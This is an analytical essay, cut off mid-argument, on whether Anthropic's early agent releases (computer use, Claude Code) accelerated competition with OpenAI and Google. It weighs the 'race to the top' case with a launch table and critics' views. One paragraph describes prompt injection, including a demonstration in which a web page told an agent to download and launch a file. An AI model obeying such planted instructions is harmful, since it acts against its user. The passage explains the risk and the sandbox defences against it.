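# Safety-focused AI labs, frontier agent products and the question of race acceleration

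## The companies, the products and the order of launches

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the American AI company Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making advanced AI safer. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason and answer questions. In October 2024 Anthropic gave developers a version of Claude that could operate an ordinary computer. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, which writes and runs software in a programmer's own files. Both are agents, AI systems that take a goal and carry out a series of actions with software tools, checking results as they go. Google and OpenAI, both larger, released comparable products weeks or months later.

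People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree over whether this was good. One camp holds that a careful developer should work at the frontier, the level of the most capable models, because it can show responsible practice there and rivals will have to match it. Anthropic calls this strategy a "race to the top". The other camp fears race acceleration, in which a launch leads rivals to develop or release capable AI sooner than they otherwise would have. Its members also say that popular agents get people used to letting AI work unsupervised.

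### What makes a lab safety-focused

A safety-focused lab is a developer whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. A company can sincerely hold this aim and still increase those dangers.

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of agents, lists Anthropic as a benefit corporation, a type of company whose charter includes a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic also publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets the safeguards a model must have based on its dangerous abilities. The safeguards are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more dangerous models and stricter protection. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical report on the model that first offered computer use, placed that model at ASL-2 and reported no signs of catastrophic risk. The US and UK AI safety institutes and METR,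 an independent evaluation group, also tested the model, but the AI Agent Index notes that they reported results without judging whether Anthropic should release it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude 4 models and activates strict safety standards*, Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, as a precaution, for Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI could claim a similar history. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, partly because they feared the technology's dangers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company has continued to make public commitments to safety. In *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), it named safety as a top priority for its first computer-operating model, which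 it tested against its own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. Google has a standing internal committee on responsibility and safety, and in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described agents as systems that act "with your supervision".

Risk policies and pre-release tests therefore do little to distinguish the three companies, which differ in how much they have committed themselves to justifying. Google needs no special reason to sell an agent, but Anthropic presents itself as a response to the danger, so it has to explain why adding a capable product to the market reduces that danger. A critic can fairly ask whether OpenAI's example shows where such explanations lead.

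### From chatbot to agent

An agent can act on its own output, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. "You give them a task and they go off and do it," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) transcribed the remark in *Introducing Operator*, where he complained that the term "agent" is notoriously vague. The products at issue all run in a loop, though, in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again.

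Computer use is an agent's ability to operate ordinary software by reading screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard commands. Earlier agents mostly relied on tools that developers built for them one at a time, such as a search function or a link to a calendar. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes the new approach as making the model fit the tools people already have.

*Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) describes a small test from the day of the release, in which Willison asked the model to open his website and search it for pelicans.

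1. The user provides a computer. Anthropic supplied the model and some demonstration software but no hosted machine, so Willison started a virtual one, a self-contained copy of the Ubuntu operating system with the Firefox browser on it.
2. A program on that machine takes a screenshot and sends it to Claude with the written request.
3. Claude finds the thing to click, for instance the Firefox icon, and works out its position in pixels across and down the image. It returns a command to click at that point.
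4. The program moves the cursor to those coordinates and clicks.
5. The program sends a new screenshot. If Firefox has opened, Claude can go on to type the address. If nothing has changed, Anthropic's built-in instructions suggest taking another screenshot, since some applications are slow to start, or aiming the cursor better.
6. The loop repeats for the address, the search box and the word "pelicans", until Claude judges the task complete.

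Willison's errand worked on the first attempt. The third step had held back earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which, Willison explained, could describe a screenshot but could not reliably give the coordinates of a point on it. Anthropic called training Claude to count pixels accurately "critical". The company trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

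The product was still clumsy. Claude saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

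Anthropic tested Claude on OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in web and desktop applications, each checked by a script. Using only screenshots and at most 15 steps per task, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks. The next best screenshot-only system scored 7.7% (7.8% in Anthropic's other launch post), and people generally score 70 to 75%. Claude completed about half of the operating system tasks but under 8% of the office software tasks, where people succeed about 72% of the time. With a limit of 50 steps, its overall score rose to 22%. Three months later, OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator, its first agent.

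Agents in late 2026 are far more capable, so those scores matter mainly as a record of how weak the skill was when Anthropic began selling it.

A coding agent applies the same loop to text. It reads, writes and runs code in a developer's own files through the terminal, a window for typing commands, so it needs no screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Claude Code could search a body of code, edit files, write and run tests, and send the changes to GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. When a test fails, the agent receives the error message and can try again. In the company's early trials, Claude Code finished some tasks in one pass that would have taken a person 45 minutes or more.

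### Why agents need limits

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. It works because the model receives this text through the same channel as its other information and may mistake it for orders. Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger soon demonstrated how easy this was, using only a web page that told the computer to download a file and launch it.

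Anthropic had warned of the problem at launch. It advised developers to run computer use on a separate virtual machine, keep sensitive data away from it, allow only the websites the task required, and have a person oversee delicate work. Most of that advice amounts to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, but developers had to build it themselves. OpenAI built one into Codex, its cloud coding agent, which works on a copy of the user's code inside an isolated container. OpenAI launched Codex with internet access switched off during tasks (*Introducing Codex*, 2025), but let users turn it on less than three weeks later.

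With that change, the absence of internet access became a default, the setting a product has until the user changes it. The most important defaults for agents govern what they may do without asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent trained to request approval before it submits an order or sends an email, and to hand control to the user when a site needs a password or payment details. Google's browser agent, Project Mariner, asked for confirmation before purchases. These requests, called permission prompts, protect users only as long as users read them, which is why people also began to argue about the settings that let users skip them.

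### The launches in order

Most of the dates below come from the companies' own announcements. The date for Project Mariner is that of a demonstration at Google's headquarters, which Reed Albergotti attended and described in *Google reveals new AI capabilities built on top of its Gemini 2.0* (2024). Willison noted the Claude Code releases as they happened, covering the preview in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) and the general release in *Live blog* (2025). An API is an interface that lets a developer's program call a model, and a CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that runs in the terminal.

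| Date | Product | Company | What the agent works on | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use | Anthropic | A whole desktop, which the developer provides | Public beta for developers, through the API |
| 11 December 2024 | Project Mariner | Google | The active tab of the user's Chrome browser | Trusted testers |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI | A browser that OpenAI hosts | Research preview for Pro subscribers in the US |
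| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic | The developer's own files and terminal | Limited research preview |
| 16 April 2025 | Codex CLI | OpenAI | The developer's own files and terminal | Open-source release |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex | OpenAI | A copy of the user's code in a cloud sandbox | Research preview for Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic | As before, with links to code editors and GitHub | General release |
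| 25 June 2025 | Gemini CLI | Google | The developer's own files and terminal | Free open-source preview |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers |
| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | The user's Chrome browser | Invitation-only preview |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Folders on the user's computer, for office work | Research preview for Max subscribers |

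Anthropic released computer use 93 days before OpenAI released Operator, but the two products served different users. Anthropic announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that developers could use the feature immediately, and the AI Agent Index found no identity checks or other restrictions on customers. Computer use still required some programming skill and a machine to run it on, whereas Operator required only a browser and a $200-a-month subscription. Operator was therefore the first of the two that was useful to people who don't write software.

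OpenAI then moved faster with the general public, so Anthropic has not always been first with consumer products. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and extended it to business and university plans within about three weeks, according to its release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025). Anthropic's equivalent for ordinary browser users came later and reached fewer people. Claude for Chrome began by invitation in late August, according to Willison's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). The next step, on 16 September, covered 10,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, according to the company's *Claude in Chrome release notes* (2025).

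It holds up better for coding. Codex CLI appeared 51 days after the Claude Code preview, and OpenAI (2025) described it similarly, as a lightweight coding agent for the terminal. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, wrote that it looked like an open-source version of Claude Code from OpenAI. Google released its own terminal agent in June with 1,000 free requests a day, which Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, advertised as the largest allowance in the industry. Willison (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, wrote that he had expected terminal agents to remain a niche and was surprised to hear from so many people spending hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code. By the time Quartz published *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, Claude Code and Cowork had given Anthropic a dominant position among business customers and developers, and OpenAI was working to catch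 up.

### What was new in each Anthropic launch

In October 2024, Anthropic claimed only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "the first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". The qualifications matter because other systems, including the runner-up on OSWorld, could already operate a computer from screenshots. Google's Gemini models could already mark the position of objects in an image, a skill closely related to finding the right pixel to click, and Willison suggested that Anthropic had caught up with Google in this skill. AutoGPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, had already run OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop of planning and acting. It became famous both for the idea and for how often it got stuck.

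Anthropic added a leading general-purpose model that was trained for the task, could work across a whole desktop and was open to any developer from the first day. Google's Mariner could act only in one browser tab and was available only to testers. Anthropic chose to release early because it preferred to face the safety problems while its models were still at ASL-2.

The claim to have been first is weaker for coding agents. GitHub Copilot had been suggesting lines of code to programmers since 2021. It ran on an OpenAI model called Codex, a name OpenAI later revived for its agent (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent*, 2025). The original Codex turned plain English into code but did not carry out tasks on its own. It gave OpenAI an early lead, which the company let go as it turned to ChatGPT and other projects, according to Zeff's *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to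 Claude Code* (2026). Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had a following by 2024. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, which it promoted as an AI software engineer with its own terminal, editor and browser. Google showed an experimental coding agent, Jules, in December 2024, more than two months before Claude Code.

Developers already had several ways to hand work to an AI when Claude Code arrived. It differed from them in who made it and where it ran. Cursor, Cognition and Replit, which made another coding agent, built their products on models they bought from Anthropic. With Claude Code, Anthropic began selling a finished agent of its own, which ran in the developer's terminal instead of another firm's editor. According to Willison's chronology, it was the first such product from any of the three largest AI companies. Anthropic's customers had reason to notice, as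 did any rival that trained models and wanted programmers to use them.

Claude Code's general release in May 2025 expanded its reach more than it changed the product itself. Anthropic's *Claude 4* reports that Claude Code could now work in the background on GitHub and show its edits inside two popular families of code editor. The company also published a software kit for building other agents on the same core. The kit extended Anthropic's influence beyond its own users, because other companies could now adopt the design along with the model.

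This sequence raises two questions. The first is whether Anthropic's launches sped up its rivals. The dates alone cannot settle this. Willison observed that Operator closely resembled Anthropic's demonstration, but Google had Mariner ready for testers only seven weeks after computer use appeared, which is little time to build such a product from nothing. The answer depends on what Google and OpenAI would have released, and when, if Anthropic had waited. The second question is whether the launches changed how companies build and offer agents, including what an agent may do before it has to ask permission and who gets to use it first.

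## The case that a safety-focused developer should lead

Speeding up rivals would be a cost of Anthropic's launches, and a company can justify a cost by what it gets in return. Anthropic's leaders think they get a great deal. Their argument for competing at the frontier has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Useful safety research needs frontier models.
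3. Rivals copy good practice when a successful competitor shows that it works.
4. Such a competitor has much more influence at the frontier than behind it.
5. The gain in safety outweighs any speeding up of the race.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents the first two premises and frankly discusses the fifth. The others come mainly from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, who defended them in October 2026 in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. The conclusion follows only if all five are true, and some have much better support than others.

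### Would someone else build it?

In 2023 Anthropic based its forecast on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending could grow much further. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected. Amodei told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 Time profile, that anyone with enough money could build the technology.

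One problem with this forecast is that the people who made it helped it come true. By Anthropic's own account, several of its future founders worked out the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Defenders can answer that someone else would have found the same pattern eventually, which is probably right. But if that had happened later, the founders' work still brought powerful AI closer, which is the critics' main point.

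The reasoning also gets weaker as more people rely on it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, has defended his investment by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found it elsewhere. He concedes that the criticism is fair if an investor treats the decision as a policy for everyone who reasons the same way. Even if each investor, engineer or company is right that refusing alone would change little, they could change a lot by all refusing together.

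Anthropic accepts part of this. In June 2026, as Futurism reported, the company said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but that a meaningful pause would need several leading labs to take part. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis quotes Anthropic's explanation that this is hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The premise is therefore quite well supported for a company that stops alone, but it remains an open question for companies that might stop together, and the answer depends partly on what Anthropic does.

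Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, builds an objection on this. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his forum name, So8res (2026), he says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that job also takes on a greater duty, to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, if Anthropic builds because it cannot stop the race alone, it has to try very hard to get the race stopped.

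Amodei can point to real efforts of this kind. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and he has published an essay on pacing the frontier. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026 was an obvious place to go further. After it leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it left out some of Anthropic's ideas, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to have been turned into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and was unimpressed that the company would offer such a text as a starting point so late in the year. Someone who holds Soares's view would also be unimpressed, since one would expect a lab that thinks only a joint slowdown can work to put one near the top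 of its requests.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for thinking that safety research needs large, capable models. The problems that worry it most, such as a model that can deceive its developers, might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work well only with capable models. These include Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides for a human judge. Researchers also have to see how their methods behave as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing anyone of this will require experiments on large models.

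These are good reasons to study a frontier model, but a lab can study a model without selling it, as Anthropic did in 2022 with the first version of Claude. Product sales help fund the research. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost somewhere between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected frontier models in 2024 to cost around $1 billion. The trend suggested $10 billion for the generation after that. Amodei said he was open to government funding, but without it a lab has to find customers or investors who expect customers. Perrigo noted, however, that selling Claude more aggressively would further expose Anthropic to the market incentives it worries about.

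The premise also supports staying close behind the leader. Anthropic feared in 2023 that the most careful researchers would only ever work with systems "far behind the frontier". A lab that trails by a few months avoids this. In May 2024 Anthropic announced one of its best-known results in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers had found millions of "features", combinations of artificial neurons that represent individual concepts, and could change Claude's behaviour by turning them on and off. They used the middle-sized Claude 3 model, when a larger one was already on sale.

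Anthropic also argued that research has to reach working products, so a safety lab should know how to build the latest findings into real systems quickly. Outside researchers do seem to me to lack that ability, but this is a reason for a safety lab to have products and gives it little reason to have them first.

### Do rivals copy good practice?

A race to the top depends on rivals imitating the safer developer. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that safer technology makes more money. If customers reward safety, rivals have a selfish reason to match it. Amodei compared the alternative to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by betraying the other, but both end up worse off. He wanted to change the incentives to remove the dilemma.

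The usual example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Amodei hoped that its promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards would push competitors to make similar promises. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

The three policies share a structure. Each company names some dangerous abilities, such as helping a person make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and ties stronger safeguards to the results. The details differ. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion, and said it would release only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind defined "critical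 capability levels", called its framework exploratory and gave itself until early 2025 to put it into practice. If Anthropic's rivals copied anything, they copied the structure and worked out the details themselves.

They also had other reasons to act. METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea of such policies and recommended them to the whole industry in the same month that Anthropic adopted one. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI announced its Preparedness team and its plan for a policy a week before that summit. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this type.

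Anthropic's example and this outside pressure probably worked together. Once one company has done something, officials can more easily ask others to do it, and rivals find it harder to call the request impractical. Anthropic therefore likely brought the policies forward and influenced their shape, but it is much less clear that OpenAI and Google would have had no such policies without it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is a long post on the forum LessWrong that argues both for and against the company. It counts in Anthropic's favour that the company has "probably" improved some of its competitors' safety practices compared with what they would otherwise have been.

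Copying a safety commitment also helps only if the company is willing to keep it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, warned in Perrigo's profile that these voluntary processes could easily give way to the profit motive, and said that governments should take over setting the thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. Imitation can loosen standards as well as tighten them, because a respected leader that relaxes a rule makes it easier for others to do the same.

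Other developers have not copied some of Anthropic's more costly choices at all. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Customers who run into refusals can go elsewhere, so the market has rewarded companies that did not follow Anthropic on this. Anthropic has also continued to support export controls on advanced chips, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, remarked that OpenAI was dropping its support for them. Companies seem to copy a practice most readily when it is cheap, visible and welcome to governments, which is true of publishing a policy but not of turning away paying customers.

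The cause is also hard to establish in a more recent case. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training and appeared to be competing over which took safety more seriously. This resembles the race to the top, but pressure from worried staff and prospective shareholders could have produced much the same behaviour even if neither company had been trying to set an example. It came after a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside systems, and after more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

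### Does the influence depend on leading?

Calvin's exchange with Amodei, which grew out of the dispute over the draft bill, bears most directly on this premise. On 19 October 2026 Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response to its critics still did not address the central issue, and he listed nine things the company had done that fitted badly with its reputation. Four concerned its efforts to stay ahead: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude now "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. The others included the weakened RSP, the bill itself and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

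Amodei replied two days later that many of the things Calvin disliked followed from a theory Anthropic had held for years. He argued that a good example is "hugely more effective" when a leading company sets it, a lesson he said he had learned repeatedly. He then listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and, in his view, made AI safer. They included the work on SB 53, the biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a delay of several months before the general release of its Mythos models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer to the other objections was that the four items about staying ahead were ordinary business and predated the call to pace the frontier, that the changes to the RSP were necessary for flexibility, and that Anthropic could have handled the bill and two of its public statements better.

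Being ahead could add to a company's influence in at least three ways. First, customers and rivals take more notice of safeguards on a leading product. Second, governments listen to important companies, which is why *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* calls commercial success extremely useful for influencing policy. A critical essay, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, describes Anthropic's plan as staying at the frontier to have "a seat at the table". Third, a leader can accept a delay without falling behind, which a company with no lead cannot do. Amodei said that the Mythos delay probably used up much of a lead of several months.

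His list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, though observers disagree about how to interpret it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for the cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, noting that Anthropic released a version of Mythos with guardrails two months after announcing that the model was too dangerous for the public. Mowshowitz did not think that any of the nine decisions was a scheme, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. Even if all nine were sincere sacrifices, they would show what Anthropic does with its position, whereas Amodei's claim is about how that position affects other companies. Testing his claim requires evidence of whether rivals followed Anthropic's example, and whether they would have ignored the same example from a company in third place.

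The history of the RSP is awkward for his argument. When Anthropic published it, the company's best public model was Claude 2, which was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In mid-2024 Perrigo still described Anthropic as the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the companies building frontier systems. Yet Anthropic had its most famous success in getting rivals to adopt a safety practice during this period. Part of the trouble is that "at the frontier" can mean having one of the few best models or having the very best one. The RSP's history supports the view that a company needs to be a serious competitor before others will copy it, but not that it has to be winning.

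A lead may also provide little time. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* argues that the company's real plan, judging by its behaviour, is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead to make that AI safe before going further. One of the post's main objections is that Anthropic's lead looks likely to be less than a month. If so, the company would have raced for years to get a few weeks of safety work at the end.

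Shaya Zarkesh raised a different problem in a letter of about 1 December 2026, arguing that a developer's belief that it must lead feeds the race and hinders cooperation. Any developer can apply Anthropic's five premises to itself. If OpenAI and Google also think that safety depends on their leading, none of the three can safely let another go ahead, even one whose intentions it trusts. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had offered a way out by promising to help a safety-conscious rival that was about to build AGI first, but a company that says safety is impossible from second place could hardly make that promise.

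The best reply is that a pause requires the leading labs to take part, so a careful company has to be one of them before its agreement matters. The simultaneous training pauses in 2026 offer some support for this. They also show that a company can slow down without dropping out of the race, since both companies, according to Fortune, were careful not to slow so much that customers would leave for a better model.

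### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic once took a different view of whether it should lead. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo wrote that staff at the company, which then had about 50 people, were in awe of the model. Amodei worried that a release would set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems, so he kept Claude inside the company for further testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei gave a similar account on a podcast in February 2026, and NDTV reported his view that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the delay.

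Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It said it had begun to release Claude only once the best publicly available models had come closer to Claude's abilities. A reader could reasonably infer that Anthropic preferred not to release a model far ahead of everyone else's, but the company published no promise to that effect, and the essay gives no rule for what it would do with a better model in future.

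Several people recall hearing something firmer in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early investor, got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and study models at or beyond the frontier, but would offer the public only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to raise the standard first. A later critic reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that also invested in Anthropic, had the same impression.

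Others at the time did not hear any such promise. One Anthropic employee said that the strategy he understood before joining was looser, and involved thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. Other staff have said that the company tried to practice restraint for a while but never made it a policy. Some outsiders attributed the belief in a promise to wishful thinking, and doubted that any company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could have kept one.

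The question became urgent in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as the most capable system available to the public, which by some measures it was. Defenders pointed out that it was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was a year old, and that OpenAI surely had something stronger in preparation. They added that a strong competitor might divide investors' money and make OpenAI less profitable, though it would also be one more party that any future agreement to slow down would have to satisfy. Critics cared less about the size of the advance than about Anthropic's failure to say whether its intentions had changed.

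Two people with no obvious reason to coordinate remember their own conversations with Amodei in similar terms, so he probably did convey an intention to hold back. Their recollections cannot establish whether he meant it as a commitment. The public record does show a change in the type of restraint. In 2022 Anthropic held back a model partly because of how its release might affect competitors. Under the RSP, the company could release a model, even the best in the world, if it had adequate safeguards for the model's dangers. Nothing in that policy limited a launch because it might make others hurry.

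Supporters of leading take the 2022 episode as evidence that holding back achieves little. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and the race started within months. Amodei was more cautious, telling Perrigo he suspected that holding back was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The episode is also a poor test of whether restraint sets an example, because few people knew about the decision until Anthropic described it the following March, so rivals could not copy it. Some people suspect that word of Claude reached OpenAI and encouraged it to hurry, though this is a guess.

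### Does the gain outweigh the speeding up?

Anthropic has acknowledged this trade-off, which it called a balancing act in 2023. It wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers with outdated systems. Nobody has reliably quantified either risk, so people tend to judge the trade-off by how hard they believe AI is to control.

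The same essay describes three scenarios. If existing safety methods are nearly sufficient, less depends on Anthropic, and its work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. If safety is difficult but achievable, finding good methods and getting others to use them could be extremely valuable, and Anthropic expects to matter most in this scenario. If safety is practically impossible, the company's job is to prove it and raise the alarm so that the world stops developing AI. In that scenario, accelerating development is harmful unless the evidence arrives in time and people act on it.

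Mowshowitz, writing from outside the company, draws a similar line. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. He writes that a company can be the best available option and still be insufficient. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* allows that the plan might be optimal if there is almost no risk of AI pursuing its own goals. The main worry would then be who controls the technology, and the post suggests that ordinary human moral failings could give Anthropic a reason to gather power itself. It also defends the company because its models misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and because few other groups have a complete plan for getting through the period safely. These are substantial points, but the last would favour any complete plan, even a bad one.

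Another defence is that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the researchers who remain will on average care less about the danger, and slowing progress slightly might not be worth that. The strength of this argument depends on how much the delay is worth, which may vary with its timing. A month of delay in 2022, when few people were working on AI safety, may have been worth less than a month just before the first systems that nobody can reliably control, when researchers would have the dangerous models to study.

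Anthropic has acknowledged a weak point in its framework. It wrote that until very powerful systems exist, a world in which safety is impossible might look like one in which it is easy, and that the company should therefore act as if it might be in the bad case until it had good evidence otherwise. Someone has to judge when the evidence has changed. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he would want "very strong evidence" before telling officials there was a clear and present danger, and that such a warning would not yet have been credible. A high standard of proof protects the company from raising false alarms, but it also allows the company to keep building while it waits, and its commercial reasons to do so have grown enormously since 2024.

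Critics in late 2026 argued that this had already happened. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement timed for the run-up to Anthropic's sale of shares. According to the statement, the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Soares pointed to a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

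Coxon's resignation does not prove that the harms of leading outweigh the benefits, and many employees who know as much as Coxon did have stayed. One who joined in 2021 has said that he wrote down the events that would make him quit, and that he still thinks Anthropic is an extraordinarily good way to help. But outsiders cannot check this balance, so to accept the argument for leading they have to trust the company's judgement. That trust depends partly on whether its chief executive describes a departing critic's reasons accurately.

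## The case for releasing agent abilities early, while models are weaker

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it gave a reason for the timing that, unlike its argument for leading, does not depend on how rivals respond. It expected later models to be more dangerous and did not want one of those to be the first it taught to operate a computer. It judged that releasing the ability was "likely better" while its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, because it could then start dealing with the problems before the stakes were too high.

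Anthropic regarded computer use mainly as an easier way for a model to apply skills it already had, so its chief worries in 2024 were present-day harms such as prompt injection and election meddling. Computer use does not give a model the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. But a later model that has this ability might do more damage if it can also operate a computer, so it is better to find out before then that a web page can take control of a model.

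OpenAI would have the same reason to release early, and so would a company with no competitors. The benefit depends on when somebody starts learning from real use, and it matters little who does so as long as they share what they find. Being first therefore gives Anthropic credit only for what was learned before someone else would have released a similar product. OpenAI's Operator followed about three months later, so that period may have been short, unless OpenAI would have waited longer without Anthropic's example.

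The argument also stops applying as models become more capable. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 seven months after it launched computer use, and began the Claude for Chrome pilot three months after that. By then it could no longer say that all its models were at the level where it had expected mistakes to do little harm.

### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is a gap between what existing models could do with the right tools and what people have seen them do so far. Computer use closed one such gap, because once Claude could click accurately, it could apply its other skills to almost any program. If developers leave such gaps open while models improve, somebody will eventually close them all at once with a much stronger model.

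Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped set up the evaluation group now called METR, made an older version of this argument in 2023. He was discussing whether evaluators should publish what they learn about language-model agents, since this might attract investment and speed up progress. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, cheap improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and developers would make them in a rush once the commercial incentives grew. Making some of these improvements early would leave fewer for that rush.

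Christiano put rough numbers on this. Suppose that work on agents today brings powerful AI closer by one day. Developers would have done some of the same work later, so progress at that later stage is slower by *c* days. If a day of preparation at the later stage is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net benefit, measured in today's days, is

*cv* − 1.

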